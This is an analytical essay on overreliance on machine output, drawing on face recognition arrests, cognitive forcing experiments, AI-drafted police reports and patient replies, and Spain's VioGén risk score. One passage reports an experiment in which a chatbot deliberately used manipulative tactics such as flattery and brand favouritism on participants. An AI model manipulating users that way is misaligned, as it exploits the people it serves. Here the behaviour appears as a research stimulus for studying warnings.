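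Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, was in jail from July 2025 until Christmas Eve over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she had never visited. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, an officer appears to have compared the suspect only with her driver's licence and social media photographs. This was another check of her face, so it was no more independent than Johnston's. Bank records that placed her in Tennessee led to her release.

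Officers can also discount strong evidence that a match is wrong. In 2023, casino software in Reno, Nevada, reportedly matched Jason Killinger to a banned customer with "100 percent" certainty. Killinger was carrying a driver's licence with his photograph and a name different from the banned customer's. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, a police officer suspected him of conspiring with someone at the licensing agency and arrested him. In January 2026 the officer testified that the match had required corroboration and that there was none.

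Even a correct match may identify the wrong suspect. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a case in which an impersonator sent a supermarket manager's photographs to an undercover officer posing as a child. The software correctly matched the photographs to the manager, but police needed evidence of who had sent the messages.

A written policy that matches are only leads can fail in the same way as a notice. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. Its officers arrested him in 2024 over a cheque fraud he hadn't committed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his case proceed in November 2026, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated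 conclusion by AI".

### The police case

Police forces value face recognition because it can suggest a name when they have only a picture. British police run more than 25,000 such searches a month on their national database, according to Home Office figures in the Eurasia Review article. Forces also use live cameras to look for people they already want to find. In Western Australia, a trial scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. Police reported this as an error rate of 0.0009% of the faces scanned, but an officer responding to an alert needs to know the share of alerts that were incorrect, which was about 4%.

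Supporters of the notice compare a match to an anonymous tip, worth following up but not enough for an arrest. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said of any officer who offered a match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". On this view, careless officers are at fault, and a clear notice lets a department discipline them while others keep a useful tool. The drawback of Detroit's stricter rules is that police will sometimes have the right name and be unable to act on it, and they can no longer use face recognition to search for shoplifters at all.

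The known cases are all failures, so they can't show how well the notice works. If a detective reads it, checks an alibi and drops the lead, there is no arrest to report. But they do show that a notice can let an officer count a line-up or a second look at the photographs as further investigation.

### What a comparison within Detroit could show

Wrongful arrests are too rare, or too rarely discovered, for a count of them to show whether Detroit's rules work. If the city's three known cases occurred at random over the six and a half years covered by the audit, and the rate stayed the same, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing no cases in any two-year period and about a 16% chance of seeing none in the four years during which the court can enforce the settlement.

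The starting date is also unclear. Detroit's police chief announced new rules in August 2023, ten months before the settlement, and the limits on which crimes qualify are even older. A fall in wrongful arrests could come from fewer searches instead of better decisions. Better disclosure could raise the number of known wrongful arrests, because defence lawyers must now be told when police used face recognition and may uncover mistakes that would once have gone unnoticed.

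The department's weekly reports must give the number of searches and leads, but not how many leads were wrong. Researchers could learn more by repeating the audit on arrests made since the settlement and comparing the share of arrests that had independent evidence before and after it. This would show whether officers now take the required steps. To find out whether those steps protect innocent people, researchers would also need to follow the leads that police dropped and compare Detroit with similar cities that rely on the notice alone.

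## Making people decide before they see the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a question for themselves before they can accept a machine's answer. A similar rule now requires Detroit's police to find independent evidence against someone before putting that person in a line-up because of a face recognition match. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), cognitive forcing began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on a diagnosis.

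Hospitals can also teach doctors about errors of judgement in advance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite medical studies in which forcing at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching did. A notice that AI can make mistakes resembles a very short lesson, so these studies give some reason to expect forcing to work better than notices. They then tested forcing on AI advice, and later researchers have built on their experiment.

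### Three ways to hold back an answer

Buçinca and colleagues start from a theory that people make most decisions with quick mental shortcuts because careful reasoning takes effort. Someone who uses an AI aid all day is unlikely to study every suggestion and more likely to accept or reject suggestions based on a general opinion of the aid. The researchers tried three designs to break this habit.

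| Design | Steps | Shortcut it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Answer alone, see the suggestion, then keep or change the answer | Anchoring on the machine's answer |
| Ask for it | See only the question, and click a button to get a suggestion | Reactance: resisting advice that one didn't ask for |
| Wait | See the question, wait 30 seconds, then see the suggestion | Accepting an answer before having any idea of one's own |

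In the appeal deadline example, the first design would make a reader enter a deadline before the chatbot displayed "28 days". A reader who had found 21 days on the official page would notice the conflict, and so would one who had guessed a different number, but the one who had guessed would have no reason to prefer their own answer to the chatbot's.

Only the first design makes people commit to an answer. With the others, a person can spend the 30 seconds looking at a phone or click the button the moment it appears. The button is also partly meant to reduce underreliance, because reactance makes people reject good advice. It also lets users decide how much help to take. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), 810 participants judged whether statements about food were facts or myths and could ask for ChatGPT's decision. How they used ChatGPT varied with their usual way of making decisions.

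### Finding the carbohydrates

Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 adults in the United States and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten options. A simulated AI gave suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the key ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrate. For example, it might overlook the rice and suggest replacing the carrots.

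Each participant used two of nine designs, and the paper reports results for six of them. The six were the three forcing designs, a version without AI, and two that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. One of those two also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so an attentive participant could have noticed that the rice was missing.

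The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove. The researchers grouped the designs into categories. The figures don't add up to exactly 100% because they are adjusted averages.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different error when the AI was wrong | not reported | 27% | 26% |
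| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but participants still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions and did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting. When the researchers also counted the replacement ingredient, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

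Forcing also did not raise overall accuracy. The figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 points on the rest, which nearly cancels out. With the same gains and losses, forcing would reduce correct decisions overall if the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. This calculation is rough, and the 5-point loss may be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing is hardest to justify for accurate systems, unless following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

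### Who gained and who objected

The evidence for the experiment's well-known trade-off between effectiveness and popularity is weaker than it sounds. Buçinca and colleagues report that, when suggestions were wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. But on a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with immediate explanations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They found the forcing designs more complex but no more difficult.

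The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. Participants' ratings of trust and preference were higher where their performance on wrong suggestions was worse. This could mean that people dislike being made to think, or that people who trust an aid follow it more, whatever the design.

The researchers also divided participants by their "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing mostly helped the half who scored higher. But when the AI was wrong, both halves made similar gains in choosing the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the high-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the low-scoring half. The halves differed more on the full decision, where success rose from 2% to 11% in the high-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the low-scoring half. Only the high-scoring half's increase on the full decision was significant, but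 that doesn't establish that the two halves benefited differently.

The high-scoring half, who like thinking more, also objected more. Their ratings of how much they wanted to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44 under the forcing designs, while the other half's ratings didn't change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs might suit people who are less inclined to think hard, since they need more prompting and seem to mind it less.

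Professionals may be more patient than online participants. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the researcher Riva, who thinks that doctors and lawyers may accept extra steps in high-stakes work but that consumers usually abandon systems that demand effort. If Riva is right, making users decide first is a poor fit for a service like GOV.UK Chat, whose main attraction is speed.

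### Student teachers and the quiet pupil

The clearest evidence for deciding first comes from a trial reported in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, September 2026). Yan randomly assigned 240 student teachers at a Chinese university to three groups and analysed the results of 218. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. One group answered before seeing an AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading.

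One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes, finished the work and participated in other ways. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, based on the mistaken inference that this pupil was not engaged. That inference sounds sensible unless the reader checks it against the description of the pupil.

| | Decided first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
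| Right plan and reason, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right plan and reason, sound advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

With misleading advice, those who decided first did about as well as the group without AI, while those who saw the AI first did significantly worse. This result is better than in the nutrition experiment, where forcing recovered only part of the lost accuracy. One of many differences between the tasks is that Yan's students could reread all the evidence in the scenario, whereas people looking at a photograph of a meal may not know which ingredient has the most carbohydrate.

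Both groups with AI had a second chance to answer. The group that saw the AI first was also prompted to reread the scenario, but still copied nearly half of the misleading recommendations in its final answers. The trial had no version without the prompt, so the prompt may have prevented some errors, but it did not make up for the lack of an earlier judgement.

The effect of deciding first is less certain when the AI's advice was sound. The two groups' accuracy looks almost equal, but Yan's estimate, which adjusts for students' earlier scores, is also consistent with a considerable loss of accuracy from deciding first. If 66% of students who see the AI's answer first get sound-advice questions right, the confidence interval runs from about 54% to 69% for those who decide first. Yan acknowledges that the trial wasn't designed to establish that the groups were equivalent.

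### Biased recommendations and invented text

Forcing designs have also failed in several experiments. Vejandla and others tested three of them with 373 participants who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the designs reduced bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

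A possible explanation is that deciding first helps less against bias than against occasional error, because it protects people only if they don't make the same mistake as the machine. A clinician who overestimates the danger from some group of patients will write down a high risk and feel confirmed when the AI agrees. The clinician also can't check at the time whether a patient will become violent, whereas the evidence about the quiet pupil can be checked.

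*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) examined forcing in a writing task. The researchers asked 34 employees of a large company to write replies to questions about topics such as parental leave and health insurance. An LLM suggested a reply to each question, and half of its suggestions were hallucinations. The employees had the company's official document beside them, and the instructions warned them that the AI might be wrong and told them to check.

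The researchers assigned each employee one of three designs and used it in four of the eight tasks. The first made employees write their own reply before seeing the AI's, and the second made them look at the document before seeing the rest of the task. The third coloured sentences in the document by how closely they resembled the AI's reply. It makes checking easier but doesn't require it, so it doesn't meet the definition of forcing used here.

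Making people decide first improved the overall quality of their replies but didn't significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. With only about 11 people per design, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The LLM was also old, but that matters less for how people reacted, because its suggestions were fixed in advance.

The more useful finding is that employees often wrote a correct reply and then added the AI's wrong one to it. A written reply has room for both answers, whereas a multiple-choice task makes people choose one. An official who had correctly written "You have 21 days to appeal" could paste in a paragraph that gives 28 days, and the letter would contradict itself. A structural control for written work would therefore also need a step that makes the writer resolve conflicts between the two versions.

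Another design leaves out part of the AI's solution so that the user has to finish it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better. Perhaps hiding part of a path kept people from checking it by adding up its parts.

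### When the extra step becomes a formality

The easiest way to get around a requirement to decide before seeing the machine's suggestion is to give a token first answer. A clerk can pick any option, read the suggestion and then change the answer, and the records will look the same as if the clerk had thought about it. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, write that there is no simple method of assessing how much thought people put in, and propose a questionnaire. An organisation could also check how long first answers take and how often they are right. If they are no better than guesses, the requirement isn't working.

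Experimenters usually exclude people who rush, which an employer can't do with its staff. Yan excluded ten student teachers who finished the main part in under eight minutes and another twelve who failed an attention check. The benefit of deciding first remained when Yan put the excluded members of the two AI groups back into the analysis.

People who answer first may also anchor on their answer and defend it against better advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) found some sign of this when people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release. An algorithm's estimate was more accurate than people's first estimate in 42% of cases, but people accepted its advice only 30.5% of the time. Yan's trial offers less support for this worry. When the advice was sound, about a third of students' answers were wrong whether or not they had answered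 first.

Time pressure makes both problems worse. Radiologists can read a mammogram alone before opening the software's result, or look at both together. If the separate reading adds 20 seconds per mammogram, a radiologist who reads 150 a day has another 50 minutes of work. Unless the hospital reduces the workload, the radiologist will have to make up that time, and an obvious way is to shorten or skip the unaided reading.

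Habituation is another problem. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and work on "alert fatigue" among physicians. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people also learn to disregard security warnings they see repeatedly, although changing a warning's appearance can slow this. Nobody knows how quickly a forced first answer loses its effect. Buçinca's participants used each design for 13 questions and Yan's answered 12, numbers a benefits officer might get through in a morning.

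### Advice only when it is likely to help

Buçinca and colleagues suggested using the strongest designs only for the small share of decisions where they would make a difference. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* is part of later research on adapting help in this way, and treats need for cognition as one of the important differences between users. In a related approach by Noti and Chen, the software withholds advice from people who are likely to do better without it.

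In data from an earlier experiment, Noti and Chen had noticed that people's first estimates of a defendant's risk were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases. In about a third of those cases, people made their estimate worse after seeing the algorithm's. Noti and Chen therefore trained a second program on 6,250 predictions by 250 people and on whether the algorithm had come closer than each prediction to what the defendant actually did. A person first makes an estimate, and the program then determines whether to display the algorithm's.

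In their experiment, 1,096 online workers each estimated the risk for 50 defendants. The researchers compared this program with four alternatives, including a perfect version that was given the actual outcomes. They scored each estimate by squaring its error and subtracting the result from 1, so higher scores are better. A 30% risk estimate for a defendant who keeps to the terms scores 0.91.

| When people saw advice | Correctly timed | Average score | Advice accepted |
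|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | not applicable |
| Always, after a first estimate | 42.0% | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the program expected it to help | 74.1% | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Whenever it was more accurate | 100% | 0.825 | 72.3% |

Advice is correctly timed if people see it when the algorithm is more accurate than they are, and not otherwise. The program showed advice for 37% of estimates, and its users scored slightly higher than people who always saw advice. The score for the version with perfect timing suggests that better timing could help a good deal more.

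People accepted advice more than twice as often when they saw it only some of the time, even when the timing was random, so good timing can't explain most of the increase. Rarity may make advice seem more important, or people may take its appearance as a sign that they have made a mistake. Higher acceptance helps if the program chooses well, but people would probably also accept more bad advice from a program that chooses badly.

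In the full dataset behind the algorithm, 29.8% of defendants broke the terms of their release. If the share was similar in the experiment, someone who answered "30%" for every defendant would have scored about 0.79, more than the average user of the program. A court also might not regard the program's effect on errors as an improvement. Compared with people who always saw advice, its users wrongly classed fewer defendants who kept to the terms as risks (23% instead of 38%) but missed more of those who broke them (51% instead of 42%).

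With selective advice, people still have to decide first, because the program uses their estimate to assess whether they need help. The program also requires many past decisions with known outcomes. A court system has such records for released defendants, but an agency rarely finds out which of its chatbot's users later missed a deadline.

### Forcing and warnings in the same task

The 16-point fall in overreliance with forcing shouldn't be compared directly with the 12-point fall with a disclaimer on law-school questions. Bo, Wan and Anderson had everyone answer those questions before seeing the AI's advice, so their disclaimer was an addition to forcing. The medical students who ignored ChatGPT's standing notice had also chosen a diagnosis first. Warnings may have less effect once people have committed to an answer, although in the Loomis experiment they failed to change bail decisions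 whether or not people had decided first.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues directly compared a warning with a forced step. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouring a brand. Some participants saw a warning whenever a separate program detected one of these tactics, and others also had to write a reply to the warning. Two more groups learned about the tactics beforehand, with or without a forced response, and a control group had no help.

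Participants in the control group followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. The timely warning reduced this to 53.7%, the only significant improvement in the experiment. With the written reply added, participants followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other groups. About 30 people in each group were too few to establish that the reply made the warning less effective, but there was no sign that it helped.

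The forced reply came after people had read the chatbot's recommendation, so the result doesn't count against deciding first. It doesn't support generic notices either, because the warning appeared only when the program detected a problem, and so it identified which part of the conversation to doubt. The advance briefing, which was as general as a standing notice, had no significant effect on what people chose.

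## Drafts and default scores that officials sign

In some jobs, people see a machine's answer before they can decide for themselves. Police officers open reports that software has drafted, doctors find a drafted reply under a patient's message, and a risk level appears as soon as someone completes a form. Each is a default, the result that stands if the person does nothing.

Defaults become more serious when an official signs them. Suppose software writes the wrong deadline in a letter, "You have 28 days to appeal," and a benefits officer signs it without looking up the rule. The deadline is now the agency's statement. The person who receives the letter sees the officer's name and can't know that nobody checked the date.

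An official's signature makes a document seem authoritative, as the crown logo does for GOV.UK Chat, but the signature mostly affects people who never see the software. Judges, prosecutors and patients read the signed version, so they don't see warnings on the official's screen. When a machine wrote the text, a signature, like a crest, is weaker evidence that someone checked it.

### Why correcting takes more work than accepting

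Accepting a draft can take one click. To correct it, an official has to suspect an error, find the right information, rewrite the text and sometimes justify the change. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for medical notes, describes one comparison in which software drafted a note in about a minute after a 15-minute appointment, and a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

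Checking a draft also rarely benefits the official who does it. If checking takes two minutes per draft and one draft in 20 contains a serious error, an official spends an average of 40 minutes checking for every serious error in the drafts. If the software improves until only one draft in 100 has a serious error, the average rises to 200 minutes, though the remaining errors may be just as harmful.

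Someone reviewing a finished draft can also easily check only the sentences that are there, without asking what else belongs, a question that anyone starting with a blank page has to ask. *For the record* notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot for this reason.

### Police reports written from audio

Draft One, a product of the police technology company Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to write police reports from body camera audio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, investigated it in July 2025 using public records, user manuals and marketing material. EFF opposes AI-written police reports, but much of its evidence comes from Axon and its customers.

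The software doesn't process the video, so its draft is based only on what people said, which leaves a lot to interpretation. EFF asks whether, if a suspect says "yeah" just to show that they are listening, the draft might present it as agreement or even a confession. An officer who was there should be able to correct such a mistake if they notice it.

Draft One has two main controls to make officers review the text. The first is a set of bracketed placeholders where officers add details or observations. These come close to a structural control because only the officer can supply the missing information, but EFF found that officers can quickly delete them. Even filling in a placeholder only closes a gap the software has marked, and doesn't verify the surrounding sentences.

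The second control is a sign-off in which the officer acknowledges that Draft One generated the report and that they have reviewed it and made the edits needed to match their recollection. This is a weak test, because the officer has just read the draft and may now remember events the way it describes them. An officer who wrote down the main facts before opening the draft would have an independent record to compare it with.

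The software also has safeguards meant to deter officers from submitting reports they haven't read. Axon told the police department in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers bypass these safeguards on at least three occasions.

A stricter version of these controls would plant an obvious mistake in some drafts and block submission until the officer removed it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose planted errors to measure reliance, but such errors could also guard against it. An absurd sentence about a dragon would expose officers who hadn't read the report at all. However, an officer could delete it and still miss a wrong street name, so the planted errors would need to resemble the software's real ones. Any that officers missed could then end up in evidence unless the software removed them.

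Where the law doesn't require disclosure, agencies decide whether to disclose the use of AI in finished reports. This choice affects how easily they can identify those reports later. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida puts a disclosure at the bottom of each report, so it could search for the words "draft one" and find more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it couldn't produce such a list.

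### The missing draft

The officer copies Draft One's text into the police report, and Draft One doesn't keep the original after the window closes. The logs record that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer changed, so they aren't evidence that the officer reviewed the draft.

Axon chose not to store the drafts. In a recorded discussion of the product, Axon's senior product manager for generative AI said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices. Defence lawyers could ask to see a stored draft.

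Axon defended the design in a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. It said that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains fully responsible for its content, and that Draft One mirrors the existing process, in which "only the final, approved report is saved and discoverable". An Axon employee similarly told police that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version.

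The comparison has some merit, because officers have always revised their reports and courts have managed without the earlier versions. EFF replies that a Draft One report, unlike an officer's own draft, has two authors. Without the original draft, nobody can establish whether a false statement in the final report came from the software or the officer, so an officer who lied could blame the software. Careful officers also can't prove that they corrected the software's mistakes.

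The lack of records also makes it hard to tell how well the controls work. Officers may be correcting most errors or hardly any. Without waiting for evidence either way, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any police narrative that AI had helped to write. This removes the risk of uncorrected AI errors in those narratives, but police lose any time the software would have saved. EFF describes the evidence on time savings as mixed.

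### What California requires

California passed SB 524, a law on AI-written police reports, in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 524* (2025), notes that supporters of the technology point to the time it could save, and that officers still have to review and finalise the drafts. The law is meant to make that review visible to others.

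California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires police agencies to have a policy that reports written partly or wholly by AI identify every AI program used and state prominently: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer who prepared the report must also sign it. According to *SB 524*, the California Legislature's analysis of the bill behind this law, the signature verifies that the officer reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.

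The disclosure is a generic notice, so it doesn't help a judge decide which sentences to doubt. But the defence can learn from it that there is a draft to ask for, and an agency can use it to find its AI-written reports. Palm Beach was able to find its reports, but Lafayette wasn't.

By signing, officers vouch that the report's facts are true, which is a stronger claim than Draft One's own acknowledgement that the report matches their recollection. An officer may be more careful when signing the stronger statement, particularly if a lawyer might later read it aloud in court. But signing takes no longer than before, and the officer can do it without checking anything.

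The third requirement, that agencies keep the first draft for as long as the final report, is the most useful for finding out what officers do. *California Code, Penal Code* defines the first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", so an agency can't comply by saving a version that an officer has already edited. While the bill was under debate, EFF argued that Draft One could not comply because it kept no drafts.

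Comparing the two versions would show what the officer changed, but not whether the officer should have changed more, since an unedited draft may be accurate or may have gone unread. An auditor would also need the recording to determine that. The California Senate's press release on the law says that agencies must identify the video or audio a report is based on, so an auditor could compare all three.

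The same release quotes Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, who warned that police narratives too often "become the default truth". The problem she described is older than AI. Courts may already start from the officer's account, and if the officer started from the software's account, an error could pass from the software into the report and then into court without anyone independently asserting it. EFF considers the law a good first step and wants other states to go further.

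### Replies that doctors send to patients

Doctors face a similar task when software drafts their replies to patients. Biro and colleagues tested how well they check such drafts in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. They recruited 20 practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-written replies to review and edit. Four of the replies contained planted errors:

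- a misspelt medicine name;
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed any given error, and only one doctor corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, another summary of the study, reports that the average doctor missed about two thirds of the errors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty replies unedited.

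These figures imply that at least four doctors edited a given faulty reply but left the error in, since at least 13 missed the error and no more than nine sent the reply untouched. They may have softened the tone or added a greeting. An audit that treated edits as evidence of review would have counted their replies as checked.

Of the 20 doctors, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, 95% found the drafts helpful and 75% believed they were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, and that doctors are so overworked that they welcome any relief. Both explanations are plausible, but some of the doctors might have missed the blood clot or given the old vaccine advice even in replies they wrote themselves. The study can't rule out this simpler explanation because all 20 worked from drafts.

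The mix of drafts also might not match what doctors see in practice, since more than a fifth contained serious errors. If errors are rarer in real use, doctors may be even less alert, although fewer drafts would be bad in the first place.

### Drafts in daily use

Clinicians often don't use the replies to patients that AI drafts for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that use was low in real-world pilots and that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them.

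*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found higher use at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, where clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies. Those who kept more than a tenth of a draft used about 86% of its text. They wrote faster than clinicians who started from scratch but spent longer reading before acting, so their total time was about the same.

The way the software presents its drafts may explain part of the gap between these studies and Biro's. The hospital's clinicians had to choose between the draft and a blank reply, which made the draft closer to an offer than a default. In Biro's study, the reply was already there and participants had to review it.

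Letting doctors choose which drafts to use may not protect patients, because doctors may miss subtle errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports relatively more subtle errors of clinical reasoning in the drafts that clinicians had used, including failures to send a patient for urgent care or to explain when to seek help. These failures are omissions, like the missed blood clot in Biro's study. The researchers had expected doctors to reject drafts with obvious flaws and let subtle errors through. A doctor may reject a draft for its cold tone or a clumsy sentence and still accept a well-written one that leaves out the most important advice.

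The same researchers built software that checks the messages for errors, using similar past messages from the clinic as context. In principle, it could flag a particular reply as missing safety advice, which would give a doctor much more information than a standing notice. But their study tested how well the software found errors, not how doctors responded to its flags. No trial seems to have followed Biro's with a changed interface, such as one that hides the draft until the doctor has noted the most serious possible cause of the symptoms.

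### A risk score for partner violence

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how the system worked at the time. After interviewing the woman and looking at other evidence, an officer answered 35 questions, such as whether the attacker had used a weapon or had an addiction. The software weighted some answers more heavily and assigned one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. Women with higher scores could receive patrols near their home or 24-hour protection, while those with low scores mostly received follow-up calls.

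According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers could raise the automatic score by hand if they saw a greater risk, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Spanish officials gave the Times about the same figure a decade later.

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. A few days later she won a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the first report.

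Judges can also treat the score as an official finding. In 2016 VioGén rated the risk to Stefany González Escarraman as negligible. A judge, who was supposed to be a check on the police assessment, cited that score and her husband's lack of a criminal record when refusing her a restraining order. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger properly.

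Officers have practical reasons to leave a score alone. Each level brings its own protective measures, so an officer who raises a score creates work for the unit and has to find resources for the extra protection. Police unions told the Times that officers in many provinces are overwhelmed, with some responsible for more than 100 victims. An officer who accepts the score can also point to the software if something goes wrong.

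### What 95% agreement can mean

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms, argues that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and delegate their own judgement to it. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, told the Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the danger. Eticas also misstates its source when it writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score. The figure is the share of scores left unaltered, and a small group of officers could have made most of the changes.

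The Interior Ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped to reduce violence. Its figures show that repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to about 15% after 2007, though other changes in policing and the law since then could have contributed to the fall. The ministry also says that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women in the system have been killed after an assessment, and that homicide is too rare to predict accurately.

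High agreement doesn't settle the argument, because officials would also leave most scores unchanged if the scores were good. The invented figures below describe two police forces that each assess 1,000 women and leave 95% of the scores unchanged.

| | Accurate scores, careful officers | Less accurate scores, careless officers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that are too low | 50 | 200 |
| Scores that officers raise | 50 | 50 |
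| Raised scores that were too low | 50 | 10 |
| Scores left unchanged | 95% | 95% |
| Scores that stay too low | 0 | 190 |

An observer who knows only the 95% figure can't tell that the first force relies on the software appropriately while the second badly overrelies on it.

The figure may also leave out some disagreement. If officers could only raise scores, those who thought a score was too high had no way to record their disagreement. Officers also enter the answers that produce the score, so an officer who expects a higher score can go back and ask the victim more questions, and the software may then produce one without a manual change.

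The records of women who were killed are more informative, but they need to be compared with active cases overall. The Times found risk scores for 98 of these women in judicial reports, and 55 had received a negligible or low score. In 2024, 83% of active cases fell into those lower categories. If the share was similar in earlier years, partners killed women with lower scores at roughly a quarter of the rate for women with higher ones. The score therefore seems to help predict danger, and it may do so better than these figures suggest, since women with higher scores received more protection.

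But according to the ministry, 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible risk reported further harm. An officer or a judge would be unlikely to guess this from the labels.

Variation in officers' behavior would be better evidence of overreliance. Eticas cites Estévez Mendoza's suggestion that officers question the score less when they have more work. If so, the scores' accuracy can't explain all of the agreement, because scores don't become more accurate when officers are busy. Another approach would be to have officers record their own estimate before the software displays one. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies AI's influence on decisions, recommended this order to the Times.

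### The 2025 revision

Spain replaced the software with VioGén-2 in October 2024, according to its Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in effect since 30 June 2025, then changed the rules for using it and abolished the lowest risk level, which officials had called "no risk observed". The ministry explains that this name had seemed to contradict later events, since some women at that level went on to suffer serious attacks. Four levels remain, from low to extreme. Removing the label doesn't by itself make any woman safer, but the label implied more safety than the system could guarantee.

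Officers still receive an automatic level and may raise it if they have evidence that the form doesn't cover, but the rules don't provide for lowering it. This makes some sense, because a score that is too low can lead to a death, while one that is too high takes up police time. But it also means that leaving the score alone is still the easiest option.

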